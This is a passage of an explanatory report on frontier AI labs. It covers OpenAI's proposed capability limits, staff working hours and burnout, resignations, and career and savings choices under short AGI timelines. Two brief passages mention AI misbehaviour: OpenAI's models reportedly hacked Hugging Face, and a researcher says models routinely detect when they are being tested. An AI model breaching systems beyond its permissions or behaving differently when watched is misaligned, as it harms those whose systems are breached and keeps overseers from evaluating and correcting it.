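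On the day OpenAI announced that it had met its target, its chief scientist, Pachocki, argued for slowing down (Constantin 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). He wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI kept its 2028 goal but wrote that whether to proceed with rapid recursive self-improvement (RSI) must depend on human control and democratic decisions. In November it added that its reporting "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI". The goal and this statement are compatible because an automated researcher could work under human supervision without full RSI, though in practice the difference depends on how much supervision remains.

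OpenAI also gave up some dates over safety concerns. In late September, it dropped its planned successor to Astra after the model did worse in safety tests, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. Altman told staff that the company was open to slowing down and moved its stock market listing to 2027, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

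In an essay on 22 November, Pachocki proposed that labs agree not to train models beyond a common level of capability until they could better monitor such models. He suggested basing the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in material it hasn't seen. OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity, and lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing major mathematical results. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, though OpenAI doesn't know what they will be.

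This would make a lab's progress depend on what its models can do and how well it can monitor them, not on a date. But perplexity has serious gaps as a measure. Labs use different data and split text into tokens differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Perplexity also misses what models learn after pretraining. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, scored about the same, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

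Pachocki also thinks that AI could help produce many pretraining advances in quick succession "as soon as 2027", before OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated researcher. He attributes the sharp acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. If both are right, the labs reached similar points in different ways, and OpenAI's progress would depend less on its agents than its dated targets suggest. If labs agreed to a common limit, OpenAI might also have to miss the March 2028 target even if it could build the researcher by then.

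## Working hours, language and daily life inside the labs

Many people who build frontier models work 70 hours a week or more, and some work over 90 when a release is close. Short timelines could explain part of this, because someone who thinks the next few years will decide how AI turns out has a reason to do as much as possible now. But staff also give rivals, curiosity and pressure from managers as reasons, and startups that aren't trying to build AGI keep similar hours.

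### Reported hours

In October 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that top researchers and executives at the biggest labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week (reprinted in Hindustan Times as *AI Workers Are Putting in 100-Hour Workweeks*). Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, said that he and his colleagues were "trying to speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years", a term for finishing a video game as fast as possible. He no longer had time for social media, but got much the same pleasure from reading colleagues' theories on Anthropic's Slack. Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said everyone was working all the time and there seemed to be no "natural stopping point".

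Not everyone at the labs works these hours. Small teams that improve the main models or build new abilities into products work the longest, often continuing after lower-paid colleagues have gone home. Some companies serve food at weekends or appoint "captains", who watch a model's outputs closely for a short stint or oversee a product for several weeks.

TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) describes BBC interviews from August 2026 with current and former staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Some people at OpenAI and Anthropic described working more than 90 hours a week in pushes that could last for weeks. Meta staff said managers moved them onto AI projects with little warning, which they called being "drafted". A former employee said that anyone who refused had to quit.

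Long hours are also common at smaller companies. Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #142*, wrote that working 80 hours or more a week was becoming the norm at AI startups. Fortune (2025) reported that nearly all of the 80 employees at Rilla, which sells software for coaching salespeople, worked from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, a schedule known as "996".

| Who | When | Hours a week | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
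| Staff working on Google's Gemini models | February 2025 | 60, recommended by co-founder Sergey Brin | Fortune |
| Some OpenAI employees | Mid-2025 | Up to 80 | The Decoder, citing WIRED |
| Nearly all staff at Rilla | Mid-2025 | 72 | Fortune |
| Top researchers and executives at the biggest labs | October 2025 | 80–100 | Hindustan Times |
| A former OpenAI technical employee, while there | Until 2025 | At least 70 in most weeks | TechSpot |
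| The same person at another AI startup | 2026 | 50–60, more before releases | TechSpot |
| Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic during major pushes | 2026 | More than 90 | TechSpot |

Most of these figures are people's own estimates, and someone who is proud of working hard may round up. The journalist Lora Kelley said in a KQED discussion of 996 that some people in Silicon Valley really work such hours, while others post about them to show how hard they work. The Journal also cited corporate card data, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The data, from the expense-management company Ramp, showed a surge in Saturday takeout and delivery orders in San Francisco between noon and midnight, far above previous years and other cities. But Ramp's customers include many companies besides the labs.

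### How short timelines could lengthen the week

Suppose an engineer works 80 hours a week instead of 50 for one year, and is then so worn out that she works only 40 for the next four years. She gains 30 hours a week for one year but loses 10 a week for four, so she gets less done over the five years.

The result can change if she thinks her work matters only until AGI arrives, because she should then count each later year for less, as AGI may have come by then. A typical lab leader's timeline gives even odds of AGI by the end of 2030, or a 16% chance each year. Her four tired years then count as only about 2.6, so she loses the equivalent of 26 hours a week for one year and gains 30, which makes the year of overwork worth it. With the 2.1% yearly chance implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the four years count as about 3.8, and she loses 38, which is more than she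 gains.

Even on the short timeline, the gain is small, and it disappears if her extra hours are 12% less productive than her ordinary ones. They probably are after six 13-hour days in a row. The argument also holds only if her work affects how AGI turns out, which is easier to believe for a leading researcher than for one of several thousand engineers.

Short timelines can make a lab employee's free time more valuable. If she expects AGI to go well and give everyone plenty of leisure, she can work now and rest later. But if she thinks there is a serious chance that AI will kill everyone by 2035, she may have few evenings left with her family, and she can't make up the ones she misses. So two people who expect AGI at the same time could reasonably choose to work very different hours.

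Batson came closest to citing short timelines as a reason for working so hard. He said his group was trying to improve its understanding of models faster than the models were changing, and he thought it was succeeding. That work is worth more before the next model than after it, whether AGI is three years away or 20. He compared the intensity to his time in a Covid testing lab, where delays also did harm that later work couldn't undo.

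According to Fortune, Jacob Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff were racing because they believed no other company would act as responsibly, so Anthropic had the best chance of building very powerful AI safely. Someone who believes this has a moral reason to work late. But OpenAI's staff report hours about as long, and Coxon thinks they take the stakes less seriously. If he is right about them, people can work 90 hours a week without believing in the stakes.

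### Other reasons for long hours

Competition is the most obvious alternative explanation for the long hours, since a company can fear losing customers to a rival's chatbot without expecting AGI. Sewak described "a competition against time" in which she didn't want to leave good ideas unexplored, and the Journal found that many companies didn't need to put 80-hour weeks in contracts because rivalry and curiosity were enough to motivate staff. Aparna Chennapragada, a product chief at Microsoft, said the time between a research breakthrough and a product launch had shrunk from several years to "the gap between Thursday and Friday".

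Competitive pressure at frontier labs is hard to separate from the belief that AGI is near, because a three-month lead matters far more if AI is about to start improving itself. In mid-2025 Meta hired at least eight OpenAI researchers in about a week for its new "superintelligence" team, according to Futurism. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". Around the same time, OpenAI paused most operations for a week to let staff rest after what Gizmodo called a relentless push towards AGI. The pause suggests that OpenAI either did not consider every hour irreplaceable or thought that exhausted people work badly or leave.

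Pay is a weaker explanation for the long hours of the richest researchers, who could afford to work less. Some were already millionaires many times over in 2025 and told the Journal that they hadn't had time to spend the money. But a company that pays someone millions wants as much of that person's time as it can get. People with less bargaining power may work long hours because they fear losing their jobs. The former OpenAI employee who spoke to the BBC recalled "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs.

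Batson said he was also motivated by curiosity, calling his field "the most interesting scientific question in the world right now". Curiosity would keep him working even if he learned that AGI was 30 years away.

Such hours predate the current race to AGI. Kelley traced 996 to Chinese technology companies of the 2010s, whose managers were trying to catch up with Silicon Valley. In 2021, a Chinese high court barred employers from forcing people to work the schedule. In November 2022, before xAI existed, Elon Musk told Twitter's remaining staff to accept long hours at high intensity or leave. Fortune attributed the spread of 996 in Silicon Valley to layoffs and the pressure they put on those who kept their jobs, as well as to the rise of AI.

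AI tools may also add work. Digital Trends' *Tech giants are gaga over AI* describes unfinished research by a UC Berkeley team that spent eight months studying a technology company of 200 people. Employees who used generative AI worked faster, but they also attempted more and began working during their breaks, often without a manager asking them to. OpenAI has encouraged other companies to try four-day weeks as AI takes over routine work, but the former OpenAI employee said the company never tried one while they were there.

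The former OpenAI employee's normal week fell from at least 70 hours to between 50 and 60 after a move to another AI startup. The move is unlikely to have had much effect on when that person expected AGI, so OpenAI's workload or management probably accounts for most of the difference. Hours also peak before releases, which suggests that deadlines drive them, since a belief about the next five years should lengthen every week. Beliefs about AGI may still explain why some people accept jobs with such deadlines. Surveying a few hundred lab employees about both their timelines and their hours would give much better evidence of what drives long hours than more interviews with the most visible researchers.

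### Health and family

Many of the people the Journal interviewed said the work had worn them down and kept them from family and friends, though they repeatedly said they had chosen it. Sewak described colleagues who took no holidays and had no time for hobbies or the "people they love". At Meta, workers told the BBC that they felt on call even when they weren't working. Amin Shali, who left Google in May 2026, said that after the company moved processors and memory to AI projects, internal systems failed more often and engineers stayed up all night to fix them. His sleep and health improved after he left.

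Hieu Pham, who had worked at xAI and then OpenAI, announced in February 2026 that he was burnt out and would take his family to Vietnam, his home country, to recover. "All the mental health deteriorating that I used to scoff at is real", he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *I am burnt out*. He blamed the intensity of the work, not fear of what he was building, and said he was proud of it. He had once posted that he could finally feel "the existential threat that AI is posing".

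Lilian Weng, formerly of OpenAI, stepped down in July from Thinking Machines Lab, the AI startup she co-founded. She told colleagues that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life and couldn't keep up the pace a startup required. The Chinese technology site IT Home, summarising a Business Insider article, groups her with two executives who also gave up full-time roles this year. Greg Yang, a co-founder of xAI, has Lyme disease, and Fidji Simo of OpenAI has a chronic condition that causes palpitations and fainting. Long hours may have made it harder for Yang and Simo to cope, but their illnesses are not evidence that the work made them sick.

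People who test frontier models but don't build them also report strain. Several employees of AISI, the British government institute that tests models before release, have gone on sick leave because of stress, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*. They had tight testing schedules and worried about how quickly AI was improving. A former employee said that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can lead to a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture. AISI sells no product and pays no one in shares, so its employees' stress is the best evidence that belief itself adds to the pressure. Competition between the labs still affects AISI indirectly, because their release dates set its deadlines.

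These cases can't show how common burnout is at the labs, or whether it is more common there than among junior doctors or bankers who work the same hours.

### Rituals, phrases and titles

Most of the famous stories of AGI rituals come from OpenAI and involve Ilya Sutskever. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that he had led staff in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at the company's 2022 holiday party. He also commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI and burned it at a 2023 retreat for OpenAI's leaders, according to two people familiar with the event whose accounts to the magazine were cited by Business Insider. Tech Policy Press reports that The Atlantic's article was based on interviews with ten current and former employees.

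In 2023 Sutskever told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI". He wanted to protect the researchers because he expected governments to covet the technology, and he said going into the bunker would be optional. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) takes the remark from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. A researcher who was present told Hao that some people, including Sutskever, believed AGI would bring about "literally a rapture". Two other sources confirmed that he often mentioned the bunker, according to the extract on Slashdot.

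Sutskever began talking about the bunker more often in mid-2023, when he was losing faith that OpenAI could keep making the technical progress needed to reach AGI. His talk is therefore better evidence of how dangerous he thought AGI would be than of how soon he expected it. The chant is also hard to interpret, because people join in at parties for many reasons. The researcher who spoke of a "rapture" was describing a group within the company. Sutskever left in 2024, and many of OpenAI's current staff have never worked with him.

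Some labs use "AGI" or "superintelligence" in job titles and team names. Shane Legg is Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, and OpenAI had an "AGI Readiness" team until October 2024. Meta chose "superintelligence" for a team it was trying to fill with researchers from other labs, so the name was partly an advertisement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei dislikes the term "AGI", so its absence from job titles there would be weak evidence of what staff expect.

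The everyday language that journalists have recorded at the other labs is mostly about effort. Several top researchers compared their circumstances to war in the Journal's article, and Meta's staff spoke of being drafted. Because the researchers chose to be there and Meta's staff often had no say, their shared military vocabulary doesn't show that they share a belief. Much less has been reported about xAI's working culture, and Musk's message to Twitter's staff is not a substitute for that reporting.

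### Group chats, dinners and the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Staff have also talked privately about the dangers of AI, and in 2026 this talk became more organised. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gathered to discuss what to do, nine people told The New York Times. Many of those involved agreed that the companies were building AI too fast. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter followed the same month.

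Coxon's resignation on 8 September set off another round of messages. "It's what we've all been saying", one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, and another wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public". Researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed his posts in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Six people said that some staff were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. Two said colleagues joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed and the safety chats they were in.

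These accounts came from a dozen employees across the companies, and a chat about AI safety attracts people who already worry about it. "All" in the first message probably meant the members of that chat, not Anthropic's whole staff. Still, the messages support Coxon's claim that people at the labs expressed more fear in private than in public. Connor Leahy, who runs the American branch of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, thought many had kept quiet because they feared seeming alarmist.

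After Coxon left, more lab staff spoke under their own names. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI companies needed to "slow down". Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind said he was "worried that AI will kill us all", through either near-term or long-term risks. Neither gave a date for AGI.

Executives who agreed with their staff had reasons not to slow down alone. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list their shares, and Chinese startups had competitive models. Two people told the Times that the companies also feared breaking antitrust law if they agreed to slow down together. Sam Altman told staff that week that OpenAI was open to slowing down, but he meant alongside rival labs.

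On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It had started as a small side project to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers jointly "hold a company to its safety commitments". The Times did not report how many people had joined, or what they would do if a company broke a commitment. The coalition's influence will depend on both, because a lab can replace one unhappy researcher much more easily than a whole team midway through training a model. Mishkin told staff who were considering resigning to also ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

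## Career choices made in expectation of near-term AGI

Students who drop out because of AGI usually say that time is short. Researchers who resign from labs more often object to how the companies behave, and short timelines make the objection urgent. These public cases show how people reason about their careers, but not how many others hold the same forecast without changing their plans.

### Students who left their degrees

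In autumn 2022, Joshua Clymer took a gap year from Columbia University, where he was studying mathematics and computer science. In Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), he said he didn't expect to go back. He had joined the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, where his officemate had left Stanford because AI was moving so fast. Clymer thought AI would very probably replace most jobs within two decades, not an especially short timeline given that his degree needed only two more years. His stronger reason for not returning was that he already had the work he wanted and hoped to do it while it could still help prevent a catastrophe.

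Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left for the same nonprofit, where she became a technical writer. She told *Forbes* in 2025 that she worried she "might not be alive to graduate because of AGI" (Landymore, *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*). She would normally have graduated in 2027, and a typical lab leader's forecast implies a 16% chance of AGI each year, or about 29% over the two years after mid-2025. Because Blair thought most paths to AGI ended in extinction, that forecast would have made her fear reasonable, though still unlikely to come true.

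Nikola Jurkovic, who also polled METR's staff about their timelines, finished his degree at Harvard but sympathised with people who don't. He told *Forbes* that if AI is going to automate your career by the end of the decade, each year of college takes a year off it. He guessed that AGI was four years away and full automation of the economy five or six. If full automation takes six years, a student about to begin a four-year degree would have two working years left instead of six, so the degree would need to triple the value of each year to break even. A student with one year to go would have five working years left, so finishing would need to add only 20%. Jurkovic's argument is much stronger against starting a degree than against finishing one. It also assumes that an employer will hire the student now.

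A student in Atlanta publicly weighed dropping out of university in 2026, in *Arguments for and against me dropping out*. After one year, the student was putting 15% of full effort into classes, down from about 65% in the first semester, because organising AI safety activities took up the rest. Leaving would free the remaining time and allow a move to Berkeley or Washington, where most AI safety work happens. But the student had taken no very hard courses and might lack the depth that AI safety needs. The student also called their belief in short timelines "pretty unprincipled". One reader suggested switching to an easier subject that would take about 15 hours a week and still lead to a degree. That loses some time if AGI comes soon, but keeps the usual route into a job open if it doesn't.

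Clymer told a former classmate that after GPT-4 there would be no computer science job to graduate into. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, doubts that partial automation eliminates jobs in this way. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), he pointed to radiologists, who spend only about a third of their time analysing images. AI has become very good at image analysis, yet there are more radiologists than before, and they earn about $500,000 a year in the United States. He also thinks it makes little sense for a student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber, because the pay gap is still so large that it may take many years to close. Todd expects employment to fall once AI can do all of a job, so his examples apply to the years before AGI.

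### A PhD or a lab job

A PhD takes three to seven years depending on the country, which *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* calls a long time for anyone who thinks timelines might be short. An undergraduate in the class of 2028, who asked for advice in *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development*, could not finish a PhD before 2031. If AGI has even odds of arriving by 2030, it may well arrive before that student finishes.

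Maya, a hypothetical graduate, has to choose at the end of 2026 between a job at a frontier lab and a five-year PhD. She would work until 2056 either way, and she assumes that nothing she does after AGI arrives will matter. She thinks a year of PhD research is worth half as much as a year at the lab, but a PhD would make every later year 1.5 times as valuable. She weights each year by the chance that AGI has not arrived by the start of that year. A median arrival date of 2030 implies a 16% chance of AGI each year until it arrives, and a median of 2045 implies 3.6%.

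| | Median 2030 | Median 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI arrives before she finishes the PhD | 58% | 17% |
| Value of the lab job, in years of lab work before AGI | 6.3 | 18.6 |
| Value of research during the PhD | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Value of work after the PhD | 3.9 | 20.9 |
| Total value of the PhD path | 5.7 | 23.2 |
| How much the PhD must improve later work to break even | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |

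The lab job is about 9% ahead if the median is 2030, and the PhD is 25% ahead if it is 2045. If Maya thinks the two medians are equally likely to be right, the PhD is about 17% ahead, because the later date gives her many more years to use the better training.

The figure of 1.5 is a guess, and the choice depends on it. If the PhD would make Maya's later work less than about 1.2 times as valuable, she should take the job on either timeline. If it would make the work more than 1.7 times as valuable, she should do the PhD on either. Her timeline matters only if her answer lies in between. Lawsen (2023), an adviser at 80,000 Hours, similarly argues in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* that a person's fit with a particular PhD and supervisor matters much more than the forecast. He used a Metaculus question on which the median forecast for AGI was July 2027. Users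 gave a 41% chance that AGI would come after January 2029 and a 9% chance that it already existed. On those figures, a six-year delay would leave a career with 41/91, or 45%, of its value, so the delay would be worthwhile if it made the person a little more than twice as effective.

Lawsen thought this overstated the downside of a PhD, because PhD students do research as well as study, and some careers require a PhD. Leaving a PhD is also easier than getting into one, so a student whose timeline shortens can still change course. But he noted that AGI is most likely to come soon if it comes from scaling up current methods, and that academics find it hard to work on the largest models. If AGI does come soon, Maya's PhD research would probably be worth less than half as much as lab work.

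One reader of Lawsen's post pointed out that the AI safety field was growing quickly, so a year of work done early is worth more than one done later, when many others are doing it. The reader put the difference at 10% to 20% a year when the danger arrives, and thought a year of work in 2023 might be worth three to ten times as much as one in 2033. Ten years of compounding at those rates gives 2.6 to 6.2 times, so the top of the reader's range needs faster growth. If each year Maya waits makes a year of her work 15% less valuable, her 2045 median gives almost the same result as the 2030 median did, and the lab job again comes out ahead. Someone with long timelines could therefore reasonably skip the PhD because the field will be crowded later.

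Lawsen replied that some work becomes more valuable as AGI approaches, because people will know more about what AGI looks like. A growing field full of beginners also needs experienced people to lead them, and a PhD takes up the least experienced years of a career rather than the best ones. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that the alternatives are usually much worse at training people to lead research. He doesn't recommend a PhD for most roles, and he advises anyone who mainly wants to run experiments well to join a strong team as a research engineer. Maya's choice depends on which of these jobs she wants in 2032.

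### Published advice for short timelines

80,000 Hours, which had advised on many kinds of career, turned its attention mainly to AGI in April 2025. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it asked readers to check whether their work fitted their own timelines and whether they should choose work that would produce results sooner. It still didn't think that everyone who wanted to do good should work on AI.

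In *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it*, 80,000 Hours expects that if AGI arrives in three to five years, unusually good opportunities will last for another one to ten while AI transforms the economy. It therefore advises planning for a window of four to 15 years. It suggests that people under 24 should mostly build skills, people over 30 should mostly use the skills they have, and those in between could do either.

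One of its rules of thumb is that spending a year to become 30% more productive is probably worthwhile. Over a four-year window, the remaining three years would produce 3.9 years' worth of work at the original rate, compared with four otherwise, so the choice roughly breaks even. Over 15 years, the totals would be 18.2 and 15. A five-year PhD would not be finished within the four-year window.

The same guide predicts that growth in computing power and research staff will run into limits between about 2028 and 2032, so that AGI either comes within about five years or progress slows a lot. On that view, the yearly chance of AGI is high until about 2032 and low afterwards, rather than constant as Maya assumed. If AGI hadn't arrived by the time she finished her PhD, she would probably have decades of useful work ahead. The guide therefore advises everyone to have a backup plan, and suggests that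 people who are unsure try AI work for five years, since they can probably return to their old career afterwards.

In his May 2026 interview, Todd also argued that the scenario people plan for should depend partly on their position. He described three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and said not everyone needs to bet on the earliest. A senior government official can affect AI policy this year, so the official's time is worth most in the 2029 scenario. A new graduate has little influence yet and may do more good by preparing for a later date, even if the two agree about when AGI is most likely.

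The forum post *Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI* gives a procedure for people who drop everything because they expect AGI soon, before they have the skills to help. They assign probabilities to AGI arriving in 2027, 2032 and 2042, make the best plan for each year as if it were certain, and estimate how much each plan would reduce the chance of catastrophe. They then multiply each estimate by that year's probability and follow the plan with the highest result.

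The procedure can go wrong because it judges each plan only in its own year. Suppose AGI is equally likely to come in 2027, 2032 or 2042. Plan A achieves 10 if AGI comes in 2027 and nothing otherwise, while plan B, made for 2032, achieves 8 in that year and 6 in 2042. The procedure favors A, 10 to 8, even though B has the higher total across the three years, 14 to 10. A commenter also pointed out that a person who treats one year as certain sees no value in learning about timelines, and so may never get evidence that they chose the wrong plan.

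Some writers think the advice gives short timelines too much weight. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* argues that AGI is not very likely to come very soon, and that people should also work on things that would help if it is 20 or 50 years away. Toby Ord, whose median for AI that could take over the world is 2038, told Wiblin that broad uncertainty doesn't justify picking the most convenient timeline. He wants governments to prepare for early AI while also building institutions and treaties that may take many years.

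Ord's warning applies to both short and long timelines. A student who dislikes coursework or a researcher who dislikes academic pay may find it convenient to expect AGI in 2028, while someone settled in a comfortable career may prefer 2050. One independent researcher who replied to Lawsen had avoided a PhD partly because industry paid more. The researcher later found it harder to meet academics and learn rigorous methods, and worried about having less credibility, but still thought the choice was worth it. Losses like these would matter much more in a career that lasts until 2056.

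### Staying at a lab

The case for staying is that employees may have influence when a lab first has AI powerful enough to determine the course of events. 80,000 Hours thinks the first deployment of such systems will probably be the most important moment, and that people should get into a good position for it. An employee can see results months before outsiders do, knows whom to persuade, and may be present when the company decides what to release. If a worried researcher leaves, the lab can hire someone who worries less. Samuel Marks, one of the two colleagues who backed Coxon's warning, says he works on safety at Anthropic in the hope of making extinction less likely.

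Short timelines strengthen this argument, because someone who resigns in 2026 and expects AGI in 2029 has little time to regain the same influence elsewhere. But they also make the drawbacks of staying more immediate. Someone who makes models more capable is bringing forward the moment they fear, and a junior employee may have no say when it comes. If influence keeps rising as AGI approaches, waiting for the next model will always seem better under this argument, until there is nothing left to influence. An employee can avoid this by deciding in advance what would make them leave, such as the company training a more capable model before it has a safeguard it promised.

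It is hard to tell whether employees have changed more by staying or by leaving. On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. But he gave reasons other than the resignation, and many employees who stayed had been asking for a slowdown since July.

Shares give staff a separate reason to stay, because employees usually come to own them gradually, on a vesting schedule. For example, a researcher whose $4 million in shares vests evenly over four years would give up $3 million by resigning after one year. Short timelines could make that $3 million more attractive if she thinks AGI will make the company far more valuable, or less attractive if she thinks money may mean little afterwards.

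Someone in her position may also mistake her financial interest in the shares for a moral reason to stay. She could ask herself whether she would still stay if all her shares had already vested. If shares strongly influence when employees leave, resignations across a company should cluster just after vesting dates. Axios noted that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably let their stock vest first.

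### Resignations and the reasons given

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, when his median date for AGI was 2027. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, even though he expected to lose vested shares worth about $1.7 million, according to The New York Times. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take shares back.

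Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024. He thought that neither OpenAI, nor any other lab, nor the world was ready, and said that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree. He left because he wanted to publish more freely and thought he could do more for AI policy from outside the company.

Two researchers left Anthropic and OpenAI within days of each other in February 2026. According to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, the Anthropic researcher left partly to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves", and the OpenAI researcher left over ethical concerns. Neither reported reason includes a date for AGI. The article also mentions Hieu Pham, who announced that month that he was leaving OpenAI because of burnout. Covering the three departures together makes them look like a movement, although the reasons were quite different.

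Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026). He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, so he had worked directly on making models more capable. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so he could say he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation, though he kept his shares in OpenAI.

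Coxon objected more to the AI race than to anything Anthropic had already done. He told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its rivals, but thought a company under pressure to race would end up skipping steps in overseeing its models. He said staff sometimes justified pushing ahead with what felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. He also said models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, which makes it harder to learn how they would otherwise behave. In posts quoted by TheWrap (2026), he asked other lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he wanted labs to coordinate and thought they might need to stop improving their models for a time.

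Kokotajlo and Coxon would probably have stayed if AGI had been 40 years away, or if the companies had behaved as they wanted, since both objected to how companies were approaching something they thought was close. Brundage would probably have left in either case, because he wanted independence. Blair gave up her degree simply because she expected AGI soon, but none of these three left for that reason alone. Expecting AGI soon can just as easily be a reason to stay, so it can't explain a resignation without some judgement about the employer.

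Most leavers also kept working to reduce AI's risks, the aim 80,000 Hours gives for working at a lab. Kokotajlo went on to lead a forecasting nonprofit, and Brundage moved into independent policy work.

### Turning labs down, and the missing numbers

People who never join a lab are the hardest to study, because they might turn down an offer without telling a journalist. 80,000 Hours says it is difficult to decide whether to work at a frontier lab and reports three views: nobody should work at one, worried people should work inside even the most reckless ones, and people should strengthen the most responsible company. David Krueger, an academic who has warned about extinction from AI for years, has worked on the problem at universities and on the founding team of the British government's AI institute. Clymer and Blair chose a nonprofit, but neither Marketplace nor Landymore mentions them refusing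 a lab offer.

There are some data on how many people leave the labs, but not on why. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, estimated in 2025 that about 80% of the people Anthropic hired were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. These rates imply that Anthropic lost roughly 11% of its new staff each year and OpenAI 18%. At the same rates, about 600 people a year would leave Anthropic and 1,900 would leave OpenAI, based on the LinkedIn headcounts from July 2026. Both companies were much smaller when the people in SignalFire's sample joined, so the current numbers could be quite different.

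Even if those figures are off by half, the few people who resign publicly over safety are a tiny fraction of those who leave. The rest may have left for better pay, a rival's offer, a startup of their own or a partner's job in another city. Some may have feared AI as much as Coxon did but said nothing, perhaps to protect friendships or shares. Axios wrote in February 2026 that most people at the labs still thought they could steer the technology without serious harm.

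Retention is also a poor measure of how soon staff expect AGI. Someone who expects it in 2028 may stay because the work matters or resign because it frightens them, while someone who expects it in 2060 may stay for the salary. Exit interviews could help distinguish these cases if interviewers asked when people expect AGI as well as why they are leaving. Resignations by people who stopped expecting AGI soon and left for other work would reveal the most about timelines, but they almost never make the news.

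## Saving, spending and investing

Someone who expects AGI soon might stop saving, either because they expect to be dead or because they expect machines to make everyone rich, or they might save more because they expect to lose their job. Most people who have publicly explained their choice work at AI safety nonprofits or universities. Frontier lab staff have said very little about their pensions, although some hold shares worth millions.

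### Six researchers and their pensions

In November 2026 Business Insider asked six AI safety researchers how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and whether this had changed how they saved. None works at a frontier lab, though one used to. The table is based on the accounts in Mint and Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*.

| Person | Work | Estimated risk from AI | Retirement saving |
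|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | Professor at the University of Louisville | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | Pays in as much as he can |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Founder of the policy nonprofit Balsa Research; blogs as thezvi | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Still plans for retirement |
| Nate Soares | President of MIRI; once an engineer at Google | More than 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Has paid in nothing for about a decade |
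| David Krueger | Head of the nonprofit Evitable | More than 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
| Adam Gleave | Head of the research nonprofit FAR.AI | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch | Former research scientist at Google DeepMind | A catastrophe on the scale of Covid quite likely within five years, without adequate precautions | Has changed nothing |

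Their estimates of the danger don't reliably predict what they do. Yampolskiy is by far the most pessimistic and saves the maximum, while Soares and Krueger, who give lower odds, don't save or don't plan. Mowshowitz carries on partly for his family's security and his own peace of mind. Kirsch thinks extinction is possible but preventable, and has kept his conservative investments.

Soares told the chief executive of The Atlantic in October 2026 that he had a 401(k), a US workplace pension account, from his time at Google, "but I haven't contributed for a decade". He stopped contributing when he left Google, years before ChatGPT, so changing employer may have been part of the reason. He doesn't regard extinction as inevitable and works full time to prevent it, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. Krueger's main financial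 decision was to turn down well-paid jobs at AI companies. He has also decided not to have children.

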